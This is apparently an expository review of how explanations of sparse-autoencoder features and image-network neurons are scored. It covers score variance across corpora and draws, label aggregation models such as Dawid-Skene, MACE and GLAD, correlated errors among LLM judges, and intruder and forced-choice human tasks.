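The average simulation score over more than 200 Pythia-160M features ranged from −0.12 on one draw of examples to 0.52 on another. If each feature's examples were chosen independently, those averages should differ by only a few hundredths, so something that affected many features at once probably changed between draws.

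Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that the variation in simulation scores comes from the texts used for scoring. For one feature, the explainer produced nearly identical explanations from all five draws, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 while the detection score stayed at 0.65.

Together, these four choices accounted for more variance than the type of SAE did, for every scoring method and both language models. A researcher who scores two types of SAE once each, on one corpus and one draw, therefore cannot tell whether the type with the better score is better.

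### Why corpora and draws are different

A low ICC across corpora may be due to the feature itself. Python syntax is common on GitHub and rare on Wikipedia, so an explanation of a feature that responds to it could score well on one and badly on the other. This would fit Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that a neuron's pattern can change with the collection of texts. But this account is less convincing when the corpora are alike. The Pile and C4 both contain general web text, yet the ten features with the best simulation scores on one overlapped less with the ten best on the other than chance would predict.

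A low ICC across draws has no such explanation, because the feature and the corpus stay the same. Each draw changes only which 10 of the 100 strongest examples the explainer gets, so a score that depends on the draw is partly luck. If the draws are independent, averaging detection scores over about 14 of them would raise the ICC for Pythia-160M from 0.18 to 0.75.

Luck can still matter more when a feature has more than one meaning. Suppose 10 of the 100 strongest examples have a second meaning. A random draw of 10 from those 100 would miss that meaning about a third of the time, and the explainer would then describe only the first. Variation across many draws could be a clue that the feature is polysemantic, but a single draw would not show that variation.

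The draw could affect people in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to give different groups of labellers different draws and compare their descriptions.

### An experiment that changes only the instructions

Researchers could adapt the hate-speech experiment to find out how much disagreement about features comes from the instructions. They would randomly divide labellers into three groups and give them all the same features, examples and answer options. The first group would receive only the question "Is this feature interpretable?" The second would also receive detailed guidelines that count a shared word as enough for a "yes", and the third would receive the question with detailed guidelines that require a shared meaning.

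Both sets of guidelines should be equally long, so that any difference between the guided groups would have to come from the content. In the hate-speech experiment, the prescriptive group had much more to read than the control group, and the extra reading might have made people more careful as well as better informed. The researchers could use a pilot study to estimate how many labellers and features they would need for a reliable comparison.

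If the labellers in each guided group disagreed much less with one another than those in the unguided group, much of the original disagreement probably came from people choosing their own readings. Its size would be

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{guided}}}{D_{\text{unguided}}}$$

where $D$ is the share of pairs of labels that differ within a group. The same calculation gives the 77% reduction in the hate-speech experiment, with the control group in place of an unguided one.

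People within each guided group might agree with one another, while the two groups give different answers. For the "court" feature, everyone in the shared-word group could answer "yes" and everyone in the shared-meaning group "no". That would mean people can apply either definition, and the share of features that count as interpretable depends on which one the researchers chose.

If the guidelines did little to reduce disagreement, the labellers may not have seen a pattern clearly enough to apply them. They might also have made mistakes, or the guidelines might have left out the cases on which labellers disagreed. Asking people to label some features again and give reasons would help distinguish these possibilities.

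No published study of people labelling features appears to have varied only the instructions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* recommends testing different versions of them but reports no such test. Comparing the gated-SAE study with *Jumping Ahead* cannot isolate the effect of the instructions, because the two studies used different features and examples as well as different questions.

Colin and colleagues came closest, with a human experiment that changed only the example images. They used the older forced-choice test for image networks, in which people see a feature's strongest and weakest examples before choosing between two new images. The researchers replaced the strongest examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which reveal little about the feature. People should then have been right about 50% of the time.

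They did better than that for both models tested, scoring 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Colin and colleagues attribute this to people's ability to find the right answer by working out what the feature does not respond to. An earlier study with the original images had rated ResNet-50 as more interpretable, by 83% to 80%. When Colin and colleagues measured each model from its own baseline, ViT-B/32 ranked higher.

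## What do latent-class models do with conflicting labels?

Researchers who score an explanation against human labels need one value per item, even where people disagreed. Majority vote gives them one, but it counts a careless labeller as heavily as a careful one. A latent-class model assumes that each item has one hidden true class, then uses only the labels to estimate that class and how often each labeller gets it wrong. This works well when people make independent mistakes on a clear question. If several labellers share one reading of an unclear question and others read it differently, the model must treat one reading as true and the other as error, and it can still fit the data perfectly.

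### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard latent-class model for labels comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) uses it to estimate how often observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the true answers.

Let $p_k$ be the share of items whose true class is $k$, and let $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$ be the probability that labeller $j$ gives the label $l$ to an item of class $k$. These probabilities form the labeller's *confusion matrix*. For yes/no labels, its two free entries are the probability that the labeller answers "yes" when the concept is present and the probability that they answer "yes" when it is absent. The matrix can describe a strict labeller, a lenient one, or one who always gives the same answer.

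The model also assumes that labellers err independently. Once we know an item's true class, one person's label gives no further information about another's. If $l_{ij}$ is the label that person $j$ gave item $i$, the probability of the whole dataset is

$$L = \prod_i \sum_k p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k\,l_{ij}}$$

If we knew the true classes, we could fill in the confusion matrices by counting. If we knew the matrices, we could work out the classes with Bayes' rule. The fitting algorithm, called expectation-maximisation (EM), starts from a guess and alternates between the two, as Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation of a software version, sets out:

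1. **Estimate the classes.** The probability that item $i$ belongs to class $k$ is
$$T_{ik} = \frac{p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k\,l_{ij}}}{\sum_m p_m \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{m\,l_{ij}}}$$
2. **Estimate the error rates.** Count each person's labels, weighting every item by its current class probabilities:
$$\pi^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_i T_{ik}\,[l_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i T_{ik}}, \qquad p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_{ik}$$

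Here $N$ is the number of items, and the square bracket equals 1 if person $j$ gave item $i$ the label $l$ and 0 otherwise. A common first guess for each item is the share of votes each label received. No round can lower $L$, but the algorithm may converge to a local maximum rather than the global one.

### When labels alone determine the error rates

With no answer key, the error rates have to come from how often people agree. Suppose that labeller $j$ errs at a single rate $e_j$ on yes/no items, whichever answer is true, and write $a_j = 1 - 2e_j$, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for someone who guesses. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

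$$A_{jk} = \tfrac12\,(1 + a_j a_k)$$

A single pair gives one equation with two unknowns. Three people give three equations, which we can solve:

$$a_1^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

For example, if the three agreement rates are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, the first person errs 10% of the time and the others 20% and 30%. The solution fails if one of the other two is guessing, because the denominator is then zero. It also doesn't determine the sign of $a_1$, since three people who are usually right agree exactly as often as three who are usually wrong. Researchers choose the sign by assuming that people are right more often than not.

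Full confusion matrices need more data. With $J$ labellers and yes/no labels, the model has $2J+1$ unknowns, and the $2^J$ possible answer patterns provide $2^J-1$ independent frequencies. Two labellers give 3 frequencies for 5 unknowns, which is too few. Three give 7 for 7, which is enough if both classes occur and nobody is guessing, but leaves none to test whether errors are independent. Four give 15 for 9, which makes that test possible. Many of the feature studies had one or two labellers per feature, so this model could not have estimated the labellers' error rates without further assumptions.

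MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, describes each person with fewer numbers. With probability $\theta_j$ the person gives the true label, and otherwise the person picks a label from a personal distribution $\xi_j$ without regard to the item:

$$\pi^{(j)}_{kl} = \theta_j\,[k=l] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jl}$$

For a task with five possible labels, MACE uses five numbers per person, compared with 20 in the Dawid-Skene model. For yes/no labels both models use two, and the main difference is that MACE assumes nobody does worse than chance.

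Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested six models, including these two, on four datasets. They compared how well the models recovered reference labels, predicted new labels, characterised the labellers and identified difficult items. The datasets differed in how much noise came from people answering at random, so the comparison is more informative about those people than about labellers who share an interpretation.

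### A simpler rule for neuron explanations

In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues used a simpler model related to Dawid-Skene to score explanations of neurons in image networks. They wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept named in its explanation across all 50,000 images in a test set. Paying three workers to label every image would have cost about $600 per explanation.

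A small random sample would usually miss a rare concept altogether, as in the example of Socrates and Los Angeles, so it is no substitute. Mistakes also matter more when a concept is rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, a worker who errs 13% of the time would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

For the first problem, Oikarinen and colleagues turned to *importance sampling*, which draws informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. An image matters most to the correlation when it activates the neuron strongly and contains the concept. Nobody knows in advance which images contain the concept, so they used estimates from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their estimate of the correlation is

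$$\rho \approx \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i, \qquad q_i \propto |\bar a_i\,\hat c_i|$$

where $S$ is the sample, $\bar a_i$ is the activation and $\bar c_i$ the presence of the concept (both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and $\hat c_i$ is SigLIP's guess at $\bar c_i$. Image $i$ has probability $p_i$ in an even draw and $q_i$ in the weighted one. An image that is ten times as likely to appear as in an even draw therefore gets a tenth of the weight. By their estimate, this reached the same accuracy as even sampling with about 30 times fewer images.

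To handle workers' mistakes, they fixed one error rate $\eta$ for everyone and a prior probability $\beta$ that the concept is present. If $y$ workers mark an image and $n$ do not, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the concept is present. Only the margin between "yes" and "no" counts. With $\eta = 0.13$ and $\beta = 0.01$, each additional "yes" multiplies the odds by 6.7:

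| Votes | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|
| Two no | 0.0002 |
| One yes, one no | 0.01 |
| Two yes | 0.31 |
| Three yes | 0.75 |

The 2025 study had two workers per image, so no image could score above 0.31 on votes alone. This low maximum doesn't affect the correlation, because multiplying all the values by a constant leaves it unchanged. In practice, the rule comes close to counting only the images that both workers marked.

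A second version of the rule replaces the fixed prior with SigLIP's probability for each image, kept between 0.001 and 0.999. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this version needed about a fifth as many ratings as other ways of combining votes. It also gives SigLIP a lot of influence. If SigLIP's probability for an image is 0.999 and both workers leave the image unmarked, the combined probability is still 0.96.

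### What changed in the later version

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) published a revised version as *Beyond Top Activations*, with a larger validation study and much smaller savings.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Validation study | 5 neurons, 300 images each | 10 neurons, 600 images each |
| Workers' error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Fixed prior | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Saving from importance sampling | about 30-fold | about 13-fold |
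| Saving from Bayes aggregation | about 5-fold | about 3-fold |
| Combined saving | about 150-fold | about 40-fold |
| Main study, per explanation | 90 images, 2 workers each | 180 images, 3 workers each |
| Cost of main study | $720 | $2,160 |

With the new values, three "yes" votes give a probability of 0.66, and a two-to-one majority gives only 0.15. The higher error rate also makes the earlier figure of 13% a less reliable estimate of how often crowdworkers make mistakes about plain concepts.

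How much importance sampling helps depends on how well SigLIP can recognise the concept. For about half of the ResNet-50 neurons tested, SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, and the average error of the estimated correlation fell from 68% to 9%. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, the error stayed at about 27%. The tested concepts were ImageNet categories, and SigLIP might often do this poorly on abstract explanations.

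The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 among the workers in the validation study. In the main study, kappa was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 explanations and 0.19 for those of a vision transformer. Three of the authors reached 0.77 on the validation neurons, so poor work probably explains much of the workers' disagreement there. But the supplement also lists ambiguity in the task and bad explanations as causes. One method sometimes produced the explanation "Undetermined Selectivity", and workers then had to select the images that contained it. The aggregation rule still assumes that such a question has a true answer and a 23% error rate.

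### Five explanation methods compared

The main study scored five methods on 100 neurons from each network. Linear Explanations chooses concepts whose presence, as estimated by SigLIP, predicts a neuron's activation across its whole range. CLIP-Dissect matches neurons to concepts with CLIP, and INVERT picks from the dataset's categories. Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to describe the images that activate a neuron most strongly, while MAIA is a language-model agent that can generate and edit images to test possible descriptions. The table gives the average correlations from the 2026 version, with the fixed prior and with the SigLIP prior.

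| Method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | Transformer, fixed | Transformer, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, and also under plain majority vote, though even the best scores are low. Oikarinen and colleagues say it ranked first because it fits the whole activation range, whereas the methods based on language models use the images with the strongest activations and often produce overly specific explanations.

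Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect depends heavily on the prior. On the transformer, the lead was 0.088 with SigLIP's prior (p = 0.004) but only 0.008 with the fixed one (p = 0.43). Linear Explanations also used SigLIP's estimates to choose its concepts, so if SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in certain images, the same mistake can both lead the method to choose that concept and raise the concept's score. The results were similar with SigLIP 2, but it is SigLIP's successor and may share its mistakes.

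However, SigLIP's prior brought the scores closer to the truth in the validation study, where the truth was known. The evidence that Linear Explanations beats the other three methods is also firmer, because those differences were significant at the 5% level with both priors.

### Model labellers that make the same mistakes

Labellers' errors are often not independent, and SigLIP's double role is one example. Researchers who use language models to score explanations might hope to improve the scores by polling several models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such a panel adds. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human labels per item. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the human majority.

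If the errors of $n$ labellers have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent labellers. On the MNLI items the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous it was wrong 9% of the time.

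Dawid-Skene did not correct for the panel's shared errors. It was right on 70.7% of the MNLI items, compared with 72.0% for majority vote and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members had the same error rates but erred independently. On a different part of the dataset, it did slightly better than majority vote (89.5% compared with 88.7%). When most of the panel makes the same mistake, the algorithm treats the shared answer as correct and lowers its estimate of the dissenting models' accuracy.

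Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings, since many ChaosNLI items also divide people. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent labellers. People's labels were much less correlated. Kohli's figures for ten human labels per MNLI item imply a correlation of about 0.08, which arises because some items divide people more than others.

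The 2025 study *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models were more likely than weaker ones to give the same wrong answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different providers shared errors about as much as three models from Google did.

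Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three most accurate models was right more often than the majority vote of all eleven (93.3% versus 91.5%). Effective size measures how much to trust a panel's agreement and does not predict how often the panel is right.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that adding labellers may never correct the errors caused by a false assumption of independence. In one of their constructions, every judge answers "yes" half the time whether or not "yes" is correct. When it is correct, the judges tend to vote together, for either answer, and when it is not, their votes are split. Each judge's confusion matrix is therefore uninformative, so a rule that assumes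 independence gives the votes no weight. A rule based on how lopsided the vote is becomes almost perfectly accurate as the panel grows. In a second construction, each judge does better than chance, but the judges sometimes vote together for the wrong answer, and the rule that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

Their remedy adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two vote together. It outperformed the classical methods on three real datasets, but it needs more judges. With four judges and separate pair terms for each class, the model has 21 unknowns, and yes/no labels supply only 15 frequencies to estimate them from. *JABER* (2026) instead estimates both whether the current label is correct and whether a persistent shared bias is present.

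None of these experiments used labels for model features, where a shared bias would also be hard to tell from a valid second reading. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples, but this helps only if someone has already decided what the question means.

### Fitting the model to "court"

The four labellers of the "court" passages show what happens when a shared reading breaks the assumption of independence. On the 12 passages that activate the feature, they produced only two patterns:

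| Passages | Narrow labellers | Wide labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 about law | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 4 about tennis | no, no | yes, yes |

Majority vote ties on the tennis passages, but Dawid-Skene with full confusion matrices breaks the tie. If the algorithm starts from the vote shares, each tennis passage begins with a 0.50 probability of containing the concept, which falls to 0.17 after one round, 0.015 after two and 0.0001 after three.

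The fitted model takes law as the true class, with the narrow labellers perfect and the wide labellers answering "yes" to every passage. MACE would give the wide labellers a competence of zero, the score it gives to spammers. If the concept were present in all 12 passages, the two narrow labellers would both have missed the same four, which would rarely happen if their errors were independent. The data are about 2,000 times more probable under the first account. The model therefore rates the narrow labellers as accurate because they share a reading. If only one of the four labellers had read "court" narrowly, the two accounts would have fitted equally well.

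The result reverses if we include the other 12 passages, which nobody marked, even though the labels on the tennis passages stay the same. If we start again from the vote shares, the probability for a tennis passage rises from 0.50 to 0.58, 0.72 and 0.89, and eventually to 1. The wide labellers have now answered "no" 12 times, so their labels can no longer be explained by a habit of always answering "yes". The account in which the word is the true concept and the narrow labellers missed a third of its uses now fits about four times better than the account in which law is the true concept.

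A simpler model, in which each labeller has one error rate for both classes and the concept is as likely to be present as absent, also can't determine which pair of labellers is accurate. On the 12 activating passages, one solution treats the narrow labellers as perfect and gives the wide ones an error rate of one third. The other reverses these rates and fits equally well. When the algorithm starts from the vote shares, it finds neither solution and leaves the tennis passages at 0.50, though either solution would fit about 35 times better.

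With the 2025 values, the rule that Oikarinen and colleagues used keeps the probability at the prior of 0.01 when labellers tie two-two, so the answer is law. If four of six labellers had been wide readers, the probability would have been 0.31, and the answer would then depend on who signed up.

If the feature's activation is either on or off, its correlation with "court" over the 24 passages is 1 if the true concept is the word and 0.71 if the true concept is law.

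### When aggregation is safe

Aggregating labels is sound when each item has one clear answer and labellers' errors are independent. Marking which images contain a lizard comes close to meeting these conditions. People can check the answer, most errors are lapses of attention, and a model that gives careless workers less weight will usually recover the truth. Aggregation is much riskier for the question "Is this feature interpretable?", because the model cannot distinguish a labeller with a different standard from one who makes many mistakes.

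Researchers can partly test the independence assumption when at least four people label the same items. In the model fitted to the 24 "court" passages, each narrow labeller has a one-in-three chance of missing a passage that contains the concept. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same passage about 1.3 times in 12, but they did so four times. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) reports that Dawid-Skene fails similar tests of fit, so it adds item difficulty to the model.

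Such a test would not help with the 12 activating passages, because the model reproduces both patterns exactly. But the confusion matrices show that two of the four people appear to answer "yes" to everything. Before discarding them as careless, a researcher can mix in passages that plainly lack the concept. Spammers will mark those too, while labellers who read the concept widely will leave them blank and still mark the passages about tennis. The researcher then has to decide whether to choose one reading or keep both.

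## What does modelling the difficulty of each item add?

A Dawid-Skene model gives each labeller fixed error rates, as if the same person would misjudge a blurred photograph as often as a sharp one. Models that also estimate how hard each item is can recover the right labels more often. But they treat an item that confident labellers disagree about as merely hard, so they cannot detect ambiguity on their own. Researchers can measure difficulty more easily when they know the right answer in advance, as they do when they ask people to pick out the one text that does not activate a feature.

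### The Rasch model

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it uses one set of answers to estimate both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The probability that person $j$ answers item $i$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

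where $\theta_j$ is the person's ability and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty is right 50% of the time, while someone two units above it is right 88% of the time and someone two units below it 12%. A labeller who happens to get a hard batch of items therefore doesn't look less able than one who gets an easy batch.

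Researchers who collect labels often lack the answer key that a school test has. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) tested whether item response models still work without one. They took six crowdsourced datasets that had reliable answers and fitted each model twice, with and without those answers. The two fits gave similar estimates of labellers' ability on all but one dataset. Their estimates of item difficulty matched less well.

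Two extensions of the Rasch model estimated difficulty poorly on one dataset, even though it had about 51 labels per image. People were right about 95% of the time on these images, which may have left too few errors to learn from. Item response models produced the most accurate labels on four of the six datasets, though only by small margins.

Labels alone still cannot show whether labellers are usually right or wrong, so Wullschleger and colleagues start fitting the model from the majority vote. They warn that the ability estimates of labellers who hold valid minority views could be biased.

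### GLAD

In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, a model for yes/no labels without an answer key. It multiplies skill by easiness instead of subtracting difficulty from ability:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_j\, g_i), \qquad g_i > 0$$

Here $g_i$ is the item's easiness and $\theta_j$ is the labeller's skill. Skill is zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who tends to give the opposite of the right answer, perhaps after misreading the instructions.

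On very hard items, the Rasch model predicts that nearly everyone will answer wrongly, whereas GLAD predicts that everyone will guess. GLAD's assumption is convenient when there is no answer key, because an item that nearly everyone gets wrong produces the same labels as an easy item with the opposite answer.

GLAD alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the skills and easiness values, much as the Dawid-Skene algorithm does. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to begin with, the log odds that the true label is "yes" are

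$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = g_i\Big(\sum_{\text{said yes}}\theta_j - \sum_{\text{said no}}\theta_j\Big)$$

Each vote therefore counts in proportion to the labeller's skill, and all votes count for less on a hard item.

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles. Twenty crowdworkers judged whether each smile showed real enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes, or was social. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78.1% of the images, compared with 71.9% for majority vote, a gain of ten images. Labelling every smile as social would have matched the experts on 63.8%.

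In a simulation with 50 labellers and equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD was wrong on 4.5% of images, Dawid-Skene on 8.4% and majority vote on 11.2%. The paper describes 25 good labellers for every bad one, but the ratio must be the other way round. Good labellers were right on 95% of the hard images, so a majority vote that included 48 of them would almost never be wrong. With 48 bad labellers, who were right on only 54% of the hard images, majority vote should fail on roughly 10% of all images, close to the reported figure. GLAD's advantage over majority vote therefore comes from a situation that favours it, in which near-guessers outnumber a few skilled labellers.

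### Why a divided passage looks hard

In GLAD, even the most skilled labeller's chance of being right falls to one half as an item's easiness falls to zero. Whitehill and colleagues call such an image "very ambiguous", but the formula describes people who are guessing. People can also split evenly because half are certain of one reading and half of another.

The four labellers split two against two on the tennis passages in the "court" example. If all four are equally skilled and each is right with probability $p$, the probability of the observed labels is $p^2(1-p)^2$, whichever answer is correct. This is highest at $p = 0.5$, which corresponds to an easiness of zero in GLAD. GLAD would therefore rate the tennis passages as extremely hard, although none of the four labellers hesitated over them.

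If nothing limits how far apart the skills can be, GLAD can instead treat one pair as experts and the other as guessing about tennis. This explanation fits the four tennis passages 16 times better, but it fits equally well whichever pair is treated as the experts. Either way, the tennis passages come out as harder than the law passages.

The same two labellers said "yes" on all four tennis passages, while the other two said "no". If all four were guessing and happened to split two against two each time, any of six pairs could say "yes" on a given passage, and the chance of it being the same pair on all four would be only 1 in 216. GLAD does not use this pattern because it assumes that labels on different passages are unrelated after allowing for skill and easiness.

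Small panels make the problem worse. With five equally skilled labellers, a three-two split also gives an estimated easiness of zero. So GLAD would have given the same score to the parachute and headphones items from ChaosNLI, although 100 labels per item later showed that people were split only on the parachute item.

### Telling hard items from ambiguous ones

Skilled labellers should converge on an item that is hard but has one right answer, but they will remain divided on an ambiguous one. For a hard item with an easiness of 0.5, GLAD predicts that a labeller with a skill of 1 will be right 62% of the time, compared with 88% for a skill of 4 and 98% for a skill of 8. Researchers can therefore give the disputed items to their most skilled labellers and see whether the split shrinks.

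Researchers need to measure labellers' skill on items whose answers nobody would dispute. Otherwise, the model may rate people as skilled because they sided with the majority on the disputed items. For "court", the test could use passages about judges' rulings and about cooking. All four labellers would probably do well on these and still disagree about passages about tennis.

This result needs careful interpretation. Skilled labellers may agree because they learned the same convention, or disagree because the item doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. Having the same people label the item again helps detect the second problem, since people who are guessing should change their answer about half the time.

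Response times offer weaker evidence. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three people scored each educational conversation. They took nearly one standard deviation longer on decisions that divided them than on unanimous ones, but the correlation between time and disagreement was only 0.32. A quick, even split would suggest that people had settled on different readings, though they could also have been rushing.

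### Models with more than one kind of skill

A labeller can be good at one part of a task and poor at another, or can simply draw the line in a different place. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), built a model that allows for both. The probability that person $j$ gives item $i$ the label "yes" is

$$P(l_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(w_j \cdot x_i - \tau_j)$$

where $x_i$ is a list of the item's attributes, $w_j$ is the weight that the person gives to each attribute, and $\tau_j$ is the person's threshold for saying "yes". $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve like the logistic function. The model estimates all these values from the labels, without being told what the attributes are.

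The "court" labels need only one attribute, because the wide labellers mark every passage that the narrow labellers mark. Law passages would score high, tennis passages in the middle, and the rest low. The narrow labellers' threshold would lie above the tennis passages and the wide labellers' below them. The model could then predict all four people's answers with confidence, whereas GLAD models their disagreement as guessing.

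Readings that do not nest in this way need more attributes. Welinder and colleagues showed people 200 images of "greebles", artificial creatures of two kinds. They told some people to distinguish the kinds by height and others by colour. Their model recovered two groups of labellers from the labels alone, and these matched the two sets of instructions. It also detected several people who had misunderstood an ambiguously worded instruction and reversed their answers.

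In another experiment, 40 people looked at each of 240 photographs and said whether it contained a duck. Some accepted only ducks, some also accepted grebes, and others accepted ducks, grebes and geese.

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.3% |
| GLAD | 60.4% |
| Welinder and colleagues' model | 75.4% |

GLAD did worse than majority vote. Calling every bird in the collection a duck would have been right 58.3% of the time, so GLAD's labels may mostly reflect the broadest reading of "duck". GLAD doesn't model each labeller's threshold, and it also did worse than majority vote in Welinder and colleagues' simulations when those thresholds varied a lot.

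The richer model solves only part of the problem, because it can show that people fall into groups but still produces one label per item. Welinder and colleagues could check that label for "duck" against a biological definition, but for "court" there is nothing to check against until the researchers choose a definition. The model also has many more values to estimate, and each image in these experiments had 20 or 40 labels. *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*, by Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan, three of GLAD's five creators, takes a related approach and criticises existing methods for ignoring interaction effects.

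Similar models can separate a feature's quality from a labeller's strictness when people give ratings. *VetScore* (2026) used an extended Rasch model to study how people rated the potential harm of claims about animal health. In its usual form,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = h_i - t_{jk}$$

where $h_i$ is the claim's potential for harm and $t_{jk}$ is the level at which person $j$ begins to prefer rating $k$ to the one below it. The thresholds varied substantially, and the study concluded that people used the scale differently but consistently.

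A study of features could use the same model to estimate interpretability instead of harm, from ratings of "no", "maybe" and "yes". Its labellers would have to rate overlapping sets of features, which the labellers in the gated-SAE study did not do. The model could not represent a labeller who is strict about word detectors but lenient about broad topics, because it gives each person the same thresholds for every feature.

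### Tasks with a known answer

Intruder tasks avoid much of this guesswork because researchers know which text is the intruder. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 SAE features from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations, where chance is 20%. In the ICLR 2026 version, which covers 105 features, the overall figure is 64% and the figure for the strongest activations is still 78%.

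About a third of the features had scores above 80%, and one in seven had scores below 30%. Paulo and Belrose compared two labellers' scores on 40 features to check whether they found the same features easy. The correlation was 0.87.

Each of those features had only three to five trials. With four trials, a feature that people get right 65% of the time would have about an 18% chance of scoring 100% and a 44% chance of scoring 50% or less. This much luck would make a correlation of 0.87 surprisingly high if the two labellers saw different trials. If they saw the same ones, part of the correlation could come from the particular texts. Sampling error alone gives the correlation a 95% interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.93.

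The answer's reliability also depends on how the task is constructed. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a model as the judge in intruder tests on protein sequences. In 329 of 5,640 trials (5.8%), the supposed intruder also activated the feature. One feature had this problem in 22 of its 24 trials, and removing those 22 changed whether the feature counted as interpretable. Paulo and Belrose prevented this by choosing intruders that do not activate the feature. But they highlighted random words in the intruder, and oddly placed highlights could reveal the intruder to someone who has not understood the feature.

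Older studies of image networks used the forced-choice task. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 features, each a single unit in one of nine networks. Thirty people judged each feature after seeing nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. When these examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. More recently, Colin and colleagues found that SAE features were less interpretable in four general-purpose image models than in conventionally trained models of the same size.

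Scores from tasks with different levels of chance are not directly comparable. An extension of the Rasch model adds a floor $c$ for guessing:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

where $a_i$ measures how sharply the item separates able people from less able ones. As a rough correction, $(P-c)/(1-c)$ gives the share of trials on which people knew the answer, if they guessed on all the others.

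| Task | Chance | Correct | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, all activation strengths | 20% | 65% | 56% |
| Intruder, strongest activations | 20% | 78% | 73% |
| Forced choice, most extreme images | 50% | about 80% | about 60% |

The 80% in the forced-choice task is therefore a weaker result than the 78% on the strongest activations in the intruder task, though the two tasks used different networks and labellers.

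The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random. If they can sometimes reach the right answer without knowing what activates the feature, the true floor is higher. With a floor of 60% in the forced-choice task, for example, 80% correct answers would give a corrected share of only 50%.

### Difficulty and activation strength

Researchers can also make these tasks harder on purpose. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their task for two networks with less extreme pairs of images, drawn from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and almost to chance when the examples were artificial images designed to activate the feature. Features that people found easy on extreme images were not necessarily easy on less extreme ones.

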